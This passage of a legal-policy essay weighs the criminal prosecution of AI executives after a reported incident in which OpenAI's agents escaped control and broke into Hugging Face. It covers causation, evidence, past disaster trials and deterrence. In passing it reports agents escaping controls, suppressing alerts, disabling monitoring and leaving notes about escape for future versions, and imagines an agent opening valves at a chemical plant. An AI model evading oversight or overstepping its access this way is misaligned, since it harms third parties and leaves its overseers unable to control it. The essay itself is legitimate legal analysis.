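A prosecutor also could not assume that a warning to OpenAI's leaders reached all of them. Employees told The New York Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's article. No prosecutor has charged any of the three.

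California's suit avoids the problem by naming no executive. Its defendants are the two OpenAI entities and "Does 1-100", placeholders for people or companies that the state may identify later. In Florida's civil suit, the Attorney General alleges that Altman, as well as the company, disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside OpenAI. To prosecute Altman on that basis, Florida would have to produce the warnings and prove that he received them.

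OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed out that OpenAI had published a technical report and an independent one, and had strengthened its safeguards. In a criminal trial, the defense could use the point about other laboratories to argue that OpenAI's conduct was not a gross deviation from what its competitors do, but prosecutors could use it to argue that the danger was well known in the industry. The improvements came after the intrusion, so they are poor evidence of what anyone knew before it.

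Bonta and OpenAI give different accounts of who discovered the break-in. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own monitoring discovered the break-in.

### When an agent or a user comes between

To prove causation, the prosecution must do more than show that a model contributed to a death. In Burrage v. United States (2014), a long-time drug user died after a binge that included heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Experts could not say that the user would have lived without the heroin, so the US Supreme Court held that Burrage could not receive the longer sentence that applied when a death "results" from a dealer's drugs.

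A developer whose chatbot helped a terrorist make a nerve agent could use the same argument if the terrorist was already a good chemist. Prosecutors might answer with an uplift study, an experiment that compares how far people get with and without the model. But an average improvement among volunteers does not prove that this terrorist would have failed without the model.

A member of a launch committee could be held responsible for a release even if it would have gone ahead without their vote. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected that kind of defence in 1990, in a case about a leather spray that had made users seriously ill, some with fluid on the lungs. The managers had agreed unanimously not to recall it. The court held each of them responsible, since otherwise every member of a committee could escape liability by pointing to the others. It also accepted that the spray had caused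 the illnesses, although nobody had identified the harmful ingredient, because the trial court had ruled out other explanations. That reasoning would help a prosecutor in an AI case, because engineers often cannot explain why a model took a particular step, though the records may leave no doubt that it did.

An agent's independence is a weaker defence than it sounds. A later event is most likely to break the chain of causation when it is another person's free and informed choice. An AI agent is not a person in law, so its decision to open a valve should count for no more than a dog's decision to attack, which did not prevent Marjorie Knoller's conviction in San Francisco. The executive's better defence is that nobody could have foreseen the harm. If the testers had warned that the agent might open valves at a waterworks, it would hardly matter that it opened them at a chemical plant instead.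 The defence would be stronger if they had warned only that it might leak customers' data, because the deaths would be a different kind of harm from the one the executive knew about.

Bonta argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The public interest group that sued OpenAI in September alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. These arguments about the company would not by themselves make any of its executives criminally responsible.

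Courts seldom treat a victim's ordinary carelessness as breaking the chain of causation, because it is so easy to foresee. The agents entered Hugging Face partly with login details that its users had left exposed, for example, and a chemical plant might have kept the default password on its control system.

Malicious users are a much bigger obstacle. In R v Kennedy (No 2) (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The judges held that the supplier had not caused the result because the victim had made a free and informed choice to inject himself. By the same reasoning, an English prosecutor would find it very hard to hold a developer responsible if a user deliberately killed someone with the model's help.

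American courts are sometimes less strict. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their fifteen-year-old son killed four students with a pistol his father had bought. Hours before the shooting, the school had shown the parents a violent drawing by their son, and they had not taken him home. An appeals court ruled before the trials that a jury could find the shooting foreseeable.

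The Crumbleys knew the one boy they were dealing with, whereas the head of a frontier developer knows that a few users among hundreds of millions are dangerous, but usually not which ones. The comparison is closer when staff have flagged a particular account, as OpenAI's reportedly did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports another civil case, in which a woman alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous. But the relevant decision in such a case is leaving an account open, and a moderator who had no part in releasing the model may have made it.

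### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a method for tracing responsibility through autonomous systems. They would have courts examine three features of an AI system after it has done harm:

- how it pursues goals, as a stand-in for intent;
- how it makes predictions, as a stand-in for foresight;
- how its safeguards work, as a stand-in for the standard of care.

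They want to identify the human choices that shaped the system, without treating it as a legal person. To do that, they would place the findings in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows connect developers, deployers and users to AI systems and to the harm.

In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and it creates further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user gave only a general, lawful instruction. Mukherjee and Chang argue that existing doctrines let each human avoid liability by pointing to the software's autonomy. They would trace the causes of the copying back to whoever made it likely.

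A graph of the chemical plant disaster might have one arrow from the executive's approval to the customer's access to the agent, another from the customer's instructions to the task, and another from the agent's training to its tendency to break into other systems. There is already evidence for the last kind of arrow. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI found that some training runs had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles by unintended methods, and may have reinforced the behaviour. Investigators could test other arrows by running the agent again with its safeguards restored. If it never touched the valves in a thousand attempts, the missing safeguards were probably a cause. However, a model can behave differently each time, and the original conditions may be impossible to recreate.

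The method is much better suited to proving causation than awareness. An agent's relentless pursuit of a goal is not evidence that the chief executive knew about it, and a criminal court could not accept a feature of the software as a substitute for the defendant's state of mind. Mukherjee and Chang also want to apportion culpability among everyone involved. Civil courts can divide damages this way, but a jury cannot find someone 30 per cent guilty of manslaughter. Their five case studies, none of them a homicide prosecution, concern a car collision, housing, hiring, policing and price-fixing under tort, civil rights, constitutional and antitrust law.

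Hindsight can also distort an investigation. After a disaster, an investigator can trace the deaths to one decision and leave out the thousands of similar decisions that caused no harm. OpenAI concedes, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. A jury would have to decide how those signals looked to the people who saw them at the time. The part of the method that examines safeguards would be most useful where gross negligence is enough for a conviction, because the jury could compare the defendant's precautions with those of a competent developer without having to determine what the defendant was thinking.

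### Getting the evidence

California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If California is right, the state still lacks the internal messages that a charge of recklessness would depend on.

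Delaware has served its own subpoena (Karl Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*), and Senator Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer sixteen questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Criminal investigators have stronger tools. With a judge's warrant, they can seize computers without relying on the company to choose what to hand over.

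The constitutional right against self-incrimination protects people but not companies. In Braswell v. United States (1988), the Supreme Court held that an officer who keeps a company's records must produce them under a subpoena, even if they incriminate the officer. The officer could still refuse to testify. Prosecutors often respond by granting immunity to someone more junior who was present for the relevant discussions.

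Legal privilege is harder for a prosecutor to overcome. Under Upjohn Co. v. United States (1981), conversations between employees and the company's lawyers are confidential if their purpose is to obtain legal advice. Lawyers commonly run the internal investigation after a serious incident, so the most candid interviews about who knew what may never reach a prosecutor. The privilege covers the conversations but not the underlying facts, so an AI's escape does not become privileged because an engineer told a lawyer about it.

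Courts also look at why a company commissioned a report. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's study of a data breach, because the bank would have wanted much the same study even without a lawsuit. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its findings about the intrusion, and their unpublished work could lead to a similar dispute.

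The company owns the privilege, and its interests may differ from the executive's. The Justice Department treats companies more leniently if they identify the employees responsible for a crime. A board hoping for leniency could give prosecutors its lawyers' interview notes, and the executive could not stop it.

Developers also resist disclosure by claiming trade secrets. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law that requires public disclosure of training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In a criminal case, however, a judge can let the lawyers and experts see a secret while forbidding them to share it, so a trade-secret claim is more likely to delay a prosecution than to prevent it.

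Companies routinely delete old logs, so digital evidence can be lost before anyone asks for it. In August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve every record of the intrusion, including any notes its agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). The agents may also have damaged the record. They gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems, and OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A defence lawyer could therefore question whether the surviving logs are complete.

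Even complete records may be too large to read. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes how three outside researchers had six days to examine well over a thousand transcripts and more than a million messages between agents. The researchers relied heavily on OpenAI's model Sol to do the reading, although Sol had taken part in the intrusion. They never had access to the unreleased model behind 95 per cent of the agents. A prosecutor would have more time and the power to compel disclosure, but an expert witness who had relied on one of the suspect models would face a difficult cross-examination.

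The company's own risk assessment is therefore especially important. Lawyers at Ballard Spahr advise developers to write one, and they are right that it can defeat an accusation of recklessness. But an executive who signs it also concedes awareness of the risk, which is often the hardest thing to prove. The assessment will help the defense if its writers finished it before the decision to deploy, included the worst test results and were free to recommend delay, but it will hurt if they wrote it afterwards to support a launch date. A company also can't safely send a frank version through its lawyers to keep it privileged and produce only a flattering one, because a party that relies on privileged advice in court usually has to disclose the rest of the advice on the same subject.

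### What happened after other disasters

Prosecutors have met most of these problems before. The table compares six well-known cases.

| Defendant | Main charges | Deaths | Evidence of awareness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don Blankenship, head of Massey Energy (Upper Big Branch mine explosion, 2010) | Conspiring to break mine safety rules; misleading investors | 29 | Daily reports of violations; recordings of his own calls | Guilty of a misdemeanour conspiracy, acquitted of the rest; one year in prison |
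| Stewart Parnell, head of Peanut Corporation of America (salmonella outbreak, 2008–09) | Fraud, conspiracy and selling contaminated food | 9 | Emails about shipping; false test certificates | Guilty; 28 years |
| Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, BP supervisors (Deepwater Horizon explosion, 2010) | Manslaughter; negligent pollution | 11 | Abnormal pressure readings | Manslaughter charges failed before trial; Kaluza acquitted of pollution; Vidrine pleaded guilty to it and got 10 months' probation |
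| Mark Forkner, Boeing test pilot (737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019) | Defrauding airlines | 346 | A message about having unknowingly lied to regulators | Acquitted |
| Three executives of the power company Tepco (Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011) | Professional negligence causing death and injury | 44 | A 2008 estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami | Acquitted in 2019; final for two in 2025, after the third had died |
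| Rafaela Vasquez, Uber safety driver (Tempe collision, 2018) | Negligent homicide | 1 | Video of her looking away from the road | Pleaded guilty to endangerment; three years' probation |

The daily reports Blankenship received of safety violations at the mine, and the phone calls he secretly recorded, helped to convict him. Inspectors had cited the mine 549 times in 2009 alone. In one call, he discussed an internal memo criticising the company's safety practices and said it would be a terrible document to have to hand over if a miner died. The head of the subsidiary that ran the mine, testifying under an immunity deal, described an implicit understanding that it was cheaper to pay fines than to follow the rules. An appeals court upheld an instruction that let the jury convict Blankenship if he had recklessly disregarded whether his decisions would lead to violations.

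Parnell's words were just as damaging. When he heard in 2007 that a shipment's test results were late, he replied, "just ship it". His company also sent customers certificates showing clean results for peanut products that nobody had tested. A former plant manager pleaded guilty and testified against him.

Prosecutors had to prove that Blankenship had conspired to break safety rules and that Parnell had deceived customers, and both men had left evidence in their own words. Neither was on trial for killing anyone, so prosecutors did not have to prove that a particular violation had ignited the mine or that a particular jar had poisoned a particular victim.

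The defendants who went free had more believable innocent explanations. On the Deepwater Horizon, a test of the well gave pressure readings that should have stopped the work. Experienced crew members offered a reason to disregard the readings, and the BP supervisors accepted it. Judges dismissed one set of manslaughter charges because the statute did not cover the supervisors' jobs, and prosecutors dropped the other set when they concluded they could no longer meet the legal standard. A jury then acquitted Kaluza, one of the supervisors, of a pollution offence, even though it required proof only of negligence.

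The jury considered the word "unknowingly" in Forkner's message, which otherwise looked like a confession. He had described the plane's flight-control software to regulators without knowing that engineers had extended it to more situations. Prosecutors argued that he hid the change once he found out. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept the change from him and that he was a scapegoat. Of the cases in the table, this is the clearest example of a prosecution failing because knowledge was divided among different people.

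The Tepco case comes closest to a prosecution based on a disputed forecast about AI. In 2008, engineers used a government assessment of earthquake risk to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima plant. An executive asked outside experts to study the question further, and the company had built no new sea wall when a wave of about that height hit in 2011. Prosecutors twice declined to bring charges, but a panel of citizens forced a trial. The criminal courts held that the assessment had not been reliable enough to oblige the executives to shut the plant down. Civil judges disagreed about much the same evidence. In 2022, one court ordered former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen, but a higher court reversed the order in 2025.

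Vasquez's conviction differs from the others because no colleague testified against her and she had left no incriminating messages. But her job was to watch the road, and a camera recorded her failing to do it. Such direct evidence is far more likely to exist against someone operating a system than against the people who decided how to deploy it.

Six famous cases are not a representative sample, and prosecutors chose the charges partly to suit the evidence they had. Even so, the difference between Blankenship and the Tepco executives suggests how a prosecution over AI might go. A chief executive who read that a model had a 1 per cent chance of causing mass death could argue, as Tepco's leaders did, that the estimate was too uncertain to act on. One who read that the model had failed a legally required test, then told a regulator that it had passed, would be much closer to Parnell's position.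 A prosecutor might therefore charge the lie or the broken rule and leave the deaths out of the indictment. The sentence would then depend on the penalty the legislature had set for that offence. Parnell got 28 years because his crimes included serious frauds, but the judge could give Blankenship at most one year for his misdemeanour.

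## Would the threat of prison change deployment decisions?

Stewart Parnell was sentenced to 28 years in prison after his peanut products poisoned people. The sentence could not help those victims, and it could protect others only by deterring other food executives. Much of the case for imprisoning reckless AI executives also rests on the hope of deterrence, but the first serious mistake with AI could do enormous harm.

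### What an executive stands to gain and lose

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described a potential offender as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the expected punishment, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. Suppose a chief executive will earn a $10 million bonus for releasing a model now instead of spending three months repairing it. The unrepaired model has a 1 per cent chance of killing thousands of people. If it does, prosecutors have a one-in-five chance of convicting the executive of manslaughter, which would bring a ten-year sentence. The executive would pay $20 million to avoid each year in prison.

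The chance of going to prison is 0.2 per cent, because the disaster and the conviction must both happen. The expected punishment is therefore 0.2 per cent of $200 million, or $400,000, and the bonus is 25 times as large. The sentence would have to last 250 years to offset the bonus.

A legislature could instead make it a crime to release such a model without an independent evaluator's approval, whether or not anyone is hurt. The table compares the two offences.

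| Offence | Chance of conviction | Sentence | Expected punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter | 0.2% | 10 years | $400,000 |
| Manslaughter, with the sentence doubled | 0.2% | 20 years | $800,000 |
| Release without approval | 30% | 2 years | $12 million |
| Release without approval, seldom prosecuted | 3% | 2 years | $1.2 million |

Only the expected punishment in the third row outweighs the bonus. These figures are invented, and they leave out conscience and reputation, which would stop most people from risking thousands of lives for a bonus. But manslaughter has a further weakness as a deterrent, because the expected punishment depends on how likely the executive thinks a disaster is. An executive who put the chance at one in a million would calculate an expected punishment of $40. The threat is therefore weakest against the most optimistic executives, who are also the most likely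 to release a dangerous model. By contrast, the chance of being caught releasing a model without an approval does not depend on anyone's estimate of the danger.

In Becker's model, doubling the chance of conviction has the same effect as doubling the sentence, but real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of conviction. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that there is much more consistent evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime than that longer sentences do. One explanation is that people care less about the distant future. If each year in prison counts for 10 per cent less than the year before, a 20-year sentence seems only about 35 per cent worse than a 10-year one.

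Research on companies points the same way. *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues, 2013) cites a finding that US Coast Guard inspections and monitoring reduced spills, and that how often inspections happened mattered more than how severe the penalty was. Frontier AI is in one respect easier to police than shipping, because a handful of companies release a few major models a year and a regulator could examine every one. The regulator would first have to overcome the secrecy about testing that Kierans and colleagues describe.

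### Studies of companies and their managers

The broadest evidence on corporate crime comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis of 80 results from 58 studies. It compared laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of measures. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and even that result varied with the type of study. Combinations had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals.

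This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that creating a new crime would be enough by itself to deter. But it does not show that prison fails to deter executives, because so few have gone to prison that researchers have had little to measure. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite 2016), a response to the review by a leading scholar of business regulation, praises the review's thoroughness but points out that most of its tests rest on studies with limitations.

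There are few real prosecutions to study, so some researchers ask people about hypothetical crimes instead. Simpson and colleagues asked 161 people, most of them managers or executives, to imagine themselves as a manager who breaks environmental law. In one scenario the manager ignores an order from the Environmental Protection Agency, and in the other releases a toxic substance into a waterway at far above the permitted level. Participants rated how likely they were to do the same, how likely and how serious various punishments would be, and how much the act would help their careers. They gave 237 responses in total, and 38 per cent of participants admitted to some chance of offending.

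Each one-unit rise on a scale of formal punishment, which combined the likelihood and seriousness of arrest and of a personal lawsuit, was associated with 43 per cent lower odds of offending. A one-unit rise on a similar scale of informal consequences, such as losing a job or the respect of colleagues, was associated with 51 per cent lower odds. Punishment aimed at the manager had a stronger and more consistent effect than punishment aimed at the company. Ethics training, hotlines and internal audits had no significant effect.

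Informal consequences deterred participants less when they saw a career benefit in the crime. Among participants who saw no benefit, the predicted chance of offending fell from 31 to 6 per cent as informal consequences went from mild to severe. Among those who rated the benefit at five out of ten, it fell only from 47 to 30 per cent. The head of a company racing to build highly valuable AI has far more to gain than a plant manager does.

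The study's main weakness is that the researchers did not assign the threat of punishment at random. They recorded what each participant believed, and people who already thought dumping poison was wrong may also have expected harsher punishment for it. Of the 48 manufacturers the researchers approached, only three agreed to take part, and one of those later withdrew. The formal scale also combined arrest with civil suits, so the study cannot isolate the effect of prison.

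Huo and Sooy, in *The Effect of Sanction Target on Managers' Compliance with Regulations*, varied the punishment in an experiment with real money. They put 369 participants into groups of one manager, one coworker and one investor. A rule required the manager to give all the firm's profit to the investor, but the manager risked a fine only for keeping more than 20 per cent. In some groups the fine applied to the manager alone, and in others to the coworker as well.

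More managers obeyed the rule completely when only they could be fined. When the coworker could be fined too, more of them complied just enough to avoid a penalty, apparently because they could tell themselves that they were protecting a colleague. The share who broke the enforced limit was the same in both conditions. This suggests that personal penalties might encourage an AI developer's executive to fix a danger that the required tests do not cover, but would not necessarily stop one determined to skip the tests. The fines were small, so the result is only a rough guide to the effect of a prison threat.

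### Bankers with their own money at risk

The best evidence from real decisions comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), a study of New England banks between 1867 and 1880. New laws had protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the law took effect. A banker who married after the change therefore had less of his household's wealth at stake if his bank failed.

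Banks whose managers had this protection borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for bankers whose liability had fallen the most, so they are less likely to be explained by some other difference between earlier and later marriages.

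Personal liability did not seem to hold back new technology. Koudijs and colleagues studied about 1,000 manufacturers from the 1870 census and found that firms were more likely to use steam power where banks had more capital, but that bank presidents' personal liability made no difference. This is some evidence against the concern that executives who fear liability would stop useful innovation as well as dangerous innovation.

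But the bankers faced civil liability, not prison. They lost money when their bank failed, without a jury having to find them reckless, so the punishment was much more certain than a manslaughter conviction would be. The study is better evidence for making AI executives pay damages personally than for imprisoning them.

### Whether the ICC deters anyone

*Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (Jo and Simmons, 2016) compares deliberate killings of civilians by governments and rebel groups across many countries. Jo and Simmons concluded that the Court can deter some governments, as well as rebels who want to be seen as legitimate. The rebel part of the study, which they later corrected, covers 260 groups. In the online forum OpenGlobalRights, they wrote that the evidence was just enough to justify international support for the Court.

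Heads of AI companies depend on customers, investors and governments, so they are more like the rebels who seek legitimacy than those who don't. An ICC arrest warrant would seriously harm them even if no country carried it out. However, deciding not to massacre civilians is simpler than deciding how much testing is enough, and none of the crimes the Court can prosecute covers a reckless release.

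Legal scholars still disagree about whether the Court deters atrocities. Some think it partly works, others think it is highly unlikely to prevent any, and a third group suspects that it increases violence (Dancy 2024). A leader who expects to be arrested after losing power, for example, has a reason to keep fighting. An AI executive who faced prison for an earlier release might similarly hide a dangerous fault instead of withdrawing the model. The law could reduce that incentive by giving a much lighter sentence to someone who promptly reports the fault and shuts the model down.

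Nobody has measured how AI developers respond to the threat of prosecution. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), RAND researchers consulted a panel of 24 American experts about legal and policy measures because the effectiveness of those measures was uncertain. Expert opinion may be the best evidence available, but it cannot replace evidence of how executives have behaved.

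### When no court would be left

The threat of a manslaughter charge becomes less credible as the possible disaster grows. If a model kills 1,000 people, police and courts will still be working and the public will demand a trial. If an engineered disease kills a third of the population, the government may have no time for trials. If everyone dies, the chance of conviction is zero, so a longer sentence adds no deterrence.

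Only an offence that applies before the harm occurs can deter someone from risking extinction, because no court would remain to punish them afterwards. Courts can convict someone who skips a required test or defies an order to stop, even if no harm has occurred. General endangerment offences, where they exist, could also apply before any harm occurs.

In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a similar approach for civil law. He wants people to be able to sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters, so that companies pay for risking a larger disaster before one happens and leaves no one alive to collect. A criminal court could likewise give a heavier sentence for a small accident that could easily have killed millions. This works only if small accidents come first. If a system behaved well until it was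 powerful enough to do irreversible damage, prosecutors would have no earlier case to bring.

The threat of prison may also seem unlikely to deter an executive who is willing to release a system that they think might kill them and everyone they love. That outcome is worse than any punishment a court could impose, so it is hard to see why the fear of prison would stop someone who accepts a real chance of it.

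Many executives believe that a rival would create the same danger if they stopped. Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of dying in a catastrophe if the company releases its model and a 4.5 per cent chance if it doesn't, because competitors will carry on. Holding back reduces the executive's risk of death by only half a percentage point. If an unapproved release also carried a 30 per cent chance of prison, the executive could avoid that risk completely by waiting. The prospect of prison next year may therefore deter even an executive who has given up on avoiding extinction.

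The threat of prison would probably not deter a leader who is convinced that the company's own AI would save humanity, because that leader might be willing to accept a prison sentence. But the leader also needs engineers, directors and lenders, and most of them are unlikely to feel the same way.

### Reasons not to test or write things down

If a crime requires awareness of the risk, executives have a reason to avoid learning about it. In the example of the $10 million bonus, an executive who never ran the tests might reduce the expected punishment for manslaughter from $400,000 to nothing, and the company would save the cost of the tests.

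Ramakrishnan describes the same problem in civil law, although in older industries regulators often force companies to test anyway. He argues that liability can even encourage companies to publish a model's weights, which is riskier than running the model on their own servers. A company's server logs may contain evidence that a criminal used its model for a cyberattack, but if the weights are public, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used.

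Fear of litigation also affects what people write. In 2023 a federal judge in California found that Google had failed to preserve internal chats relevant to a civil antitrust suit about app stores. The evidence showed that some employees had proposed turning off the chat history before discussing sensitive topics. Engineers who thought a message could send a colleague to prison would have a stronger reason to talk in person than those employees had, which would leave the next team to work on the model with no record of what they had found.

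### What happened to aviation reports

Aviation has the most experience with the risk that prosecution will discourage people from reporting mistakes, because it relies on pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet was taking off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility when its pilots saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. They stopped in time. Prosecutors later charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but imposed no punishment. According to the journalist Moxon, the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol says incident reports then fell by 50 per cent.

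FlightGlobal warned in an editorial of a similar reaction in Italy, where a court gave long prison sentences to a controller and three administrators over the 2001 runway collision at Milan's Linate airport. It thought aviation staff would take the sentences as a warning to avoid drawing attention to themselves. But Eurocontrol was campaigning against such prosecutions, and its Dutch figure does not show what would have happened to reporting without the trial.

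Denmark provides more evidence. Christensen (2007), in a presentation for the Danish aviation authority, recounts that in 1997 a freedom of information law forced the authority to reveal what was in its incident reports. By 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996. Reports rose after a separate change in the law. Publicity caused the drop, not prosecution, so even a law that never sent anyone to prison might discourage reporting if it made the reports public.

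In 2001 the Danish parliament voted unanimously for a new system for reporting aviation incidents. Staff must report incidents but are immune from punishment for what they report, and anyone who reveals a confidential report commits an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. A review published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, found that reports from flight crews rose by more than 75 per cent between August 2001 and July 2003. The Danish aviation authority also began to receive many air traffic reports of a kind staff had not filed before, and it received 3,617 reports in total in 2002.

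Parliament introduced compulsory reporting, immunity and confidentiality together, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from immunity. Some of it may only have reversed the earlier fall. But Dekker and Laursen find more generally that reporting increases when systems become confidential, and drops sharply or almost stops when court proceedings threaten to expose the people who report.

The staff at an AI company who first notice an escaped agent are in much the same position as the controllers. If the OpenAI team that did not raise the alarm in May had feared prosecution for letting the agents escape, its members would have had another reason to say nothing.

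This does not mean that airlines' directors should be safe from prosecution. Eurocontrol wants to protect "front-line operators" who make honest mistakes, but its policy, quoted in FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol*, does not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. An AI law could treat the engineer who reports a fault differently from the executive who receives the report and orders the release anyway. But an engineer deciding whether to report a mistake cannot be sure whether a prosecutor will later call it honest or grossly negligent.

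### Making ignorance the riskier choice

A duty to test would cover executives who never suspected a danger and so fall outside the rule on wilful blindness. If breaking that duty carried six months in prison and the same 30 per cent chance of conviction, the executive in the bonus example would face an expected punishment of $3 million for skipping the tests. Ramakrishnan suggests a civil version, in which a company that wrongfully injures someone pays extra damages if it failed to discover and disclose the harm.

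Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, instead proposes an offence, modelled on Britain's crime of failing to prevent fraud, for a company whose AI system causes harm above a set threshold. To escape conviction, the company would have to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions. Its main defence would be test results and written records, so a company that had avoided both would struggle to defend itself.

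Slabe's offence applies to companies. Making an individual prove their innocence to avoid prison would be harder to justify. He expects few convictions and hopes the law would change industry practice instead. That could happen if boards follow their lawyers' advice, but the evidence on certainty of punishment suggests that a law prosecutors hardly ever use will gradually lose its effect.

Incident reports need separate protection. The simplest rule would stop prosecutors from using a promptly filed report against the person who wrote it, while letting them use it against a superior who ignored it. Denmark's secrecy rule would be harder to copy, because outside researchers and the public also want to know when AI systems escape. An AI regulator could publish what happened and how the company fixed it without naming the staff who reported it.

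### Whether people and companies would leave

The threat of prison might drive away the careful people a developer most needs. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for giving false reassurance before an earthquake killed more than 300 people in L'Aquila. The head of Italy's national commission on major risks and several of his colleagues resigned in protest. An appeal court acquitted the scientists two years later. If AI safety staff expected to be prosecuted for honest forecasts that turned out wrong, the cautious ones might leave and people more comfortable with risk might take their place. A law that applied only to those who make the final decision, and set a high standard for recklessness, would be less likely to have this effect.

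Whole companies could also move to a country with weaker laws. This would give them little protection from manslaughter charges, since any country where people died could still prosecute. An offence of releasing a model without approval, the kind most likely to deter, would be much easier to escape this way because it normally applies only where the release takes place.

One solution is to apply the rule to anyone who offers a model to users in the country, wherever the company is based, as the EU does in its AI Act. A developer could then avoid the law only by giving up those users. The rule would still not cover a company that secretly tested a dangerous model abroad.

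Moving a frontier developer abroad would be expensive. The company would need data centres, a large supply of electricity, advanced chips that the United States can restrict, and hundreds of specialists willing to emigrate. An established American company would probably not move to avoid a testing requirement that it could meet with a few months' delay. A new company might, as might one whose leaders were already determined to ignore the rules. The risk of relocation would be smaller if several countries with large markets adopted similar offences.

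### Helping staff to refuse

Criminal liability could also change a decision by strengthening the people who argue against a release. A safety manager who says that a release is unwise can lose the argument to someone who says that a rival will launch next week. The manager would be much harder to overrule if they could say that the release is a crime and that everyone who approves it could go to prison.

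A little evidence suggests that staff need such help. In one version of Simpson and colleagues' analysis, the odds of offending were 95 per cent higher when a superior had asked for the illegal act. The result was only marginally significant, and it disappeared when the researchers controlled for all the other factors. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that where reasonable care is a defence, company lawyers can tell the leadership that better testing will protect the company, but that they lose this argument under strict liability.

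In California, making reckless release a crime would also protect employees who refuse to take part in it. The state's Labor Code forbids employers to punish workers for refusing to take part in an activity that would violate a state or federal statute. An engineer who refuses to help release a dangerous model today may not be protected, because the release may not violate any statute.

The company could still give the job to somebody more willing. A law requiring a named safety officer to approve each release in writing would make this harder to hide, because the file would contain both the first officer's refusal and the replacement's signature.
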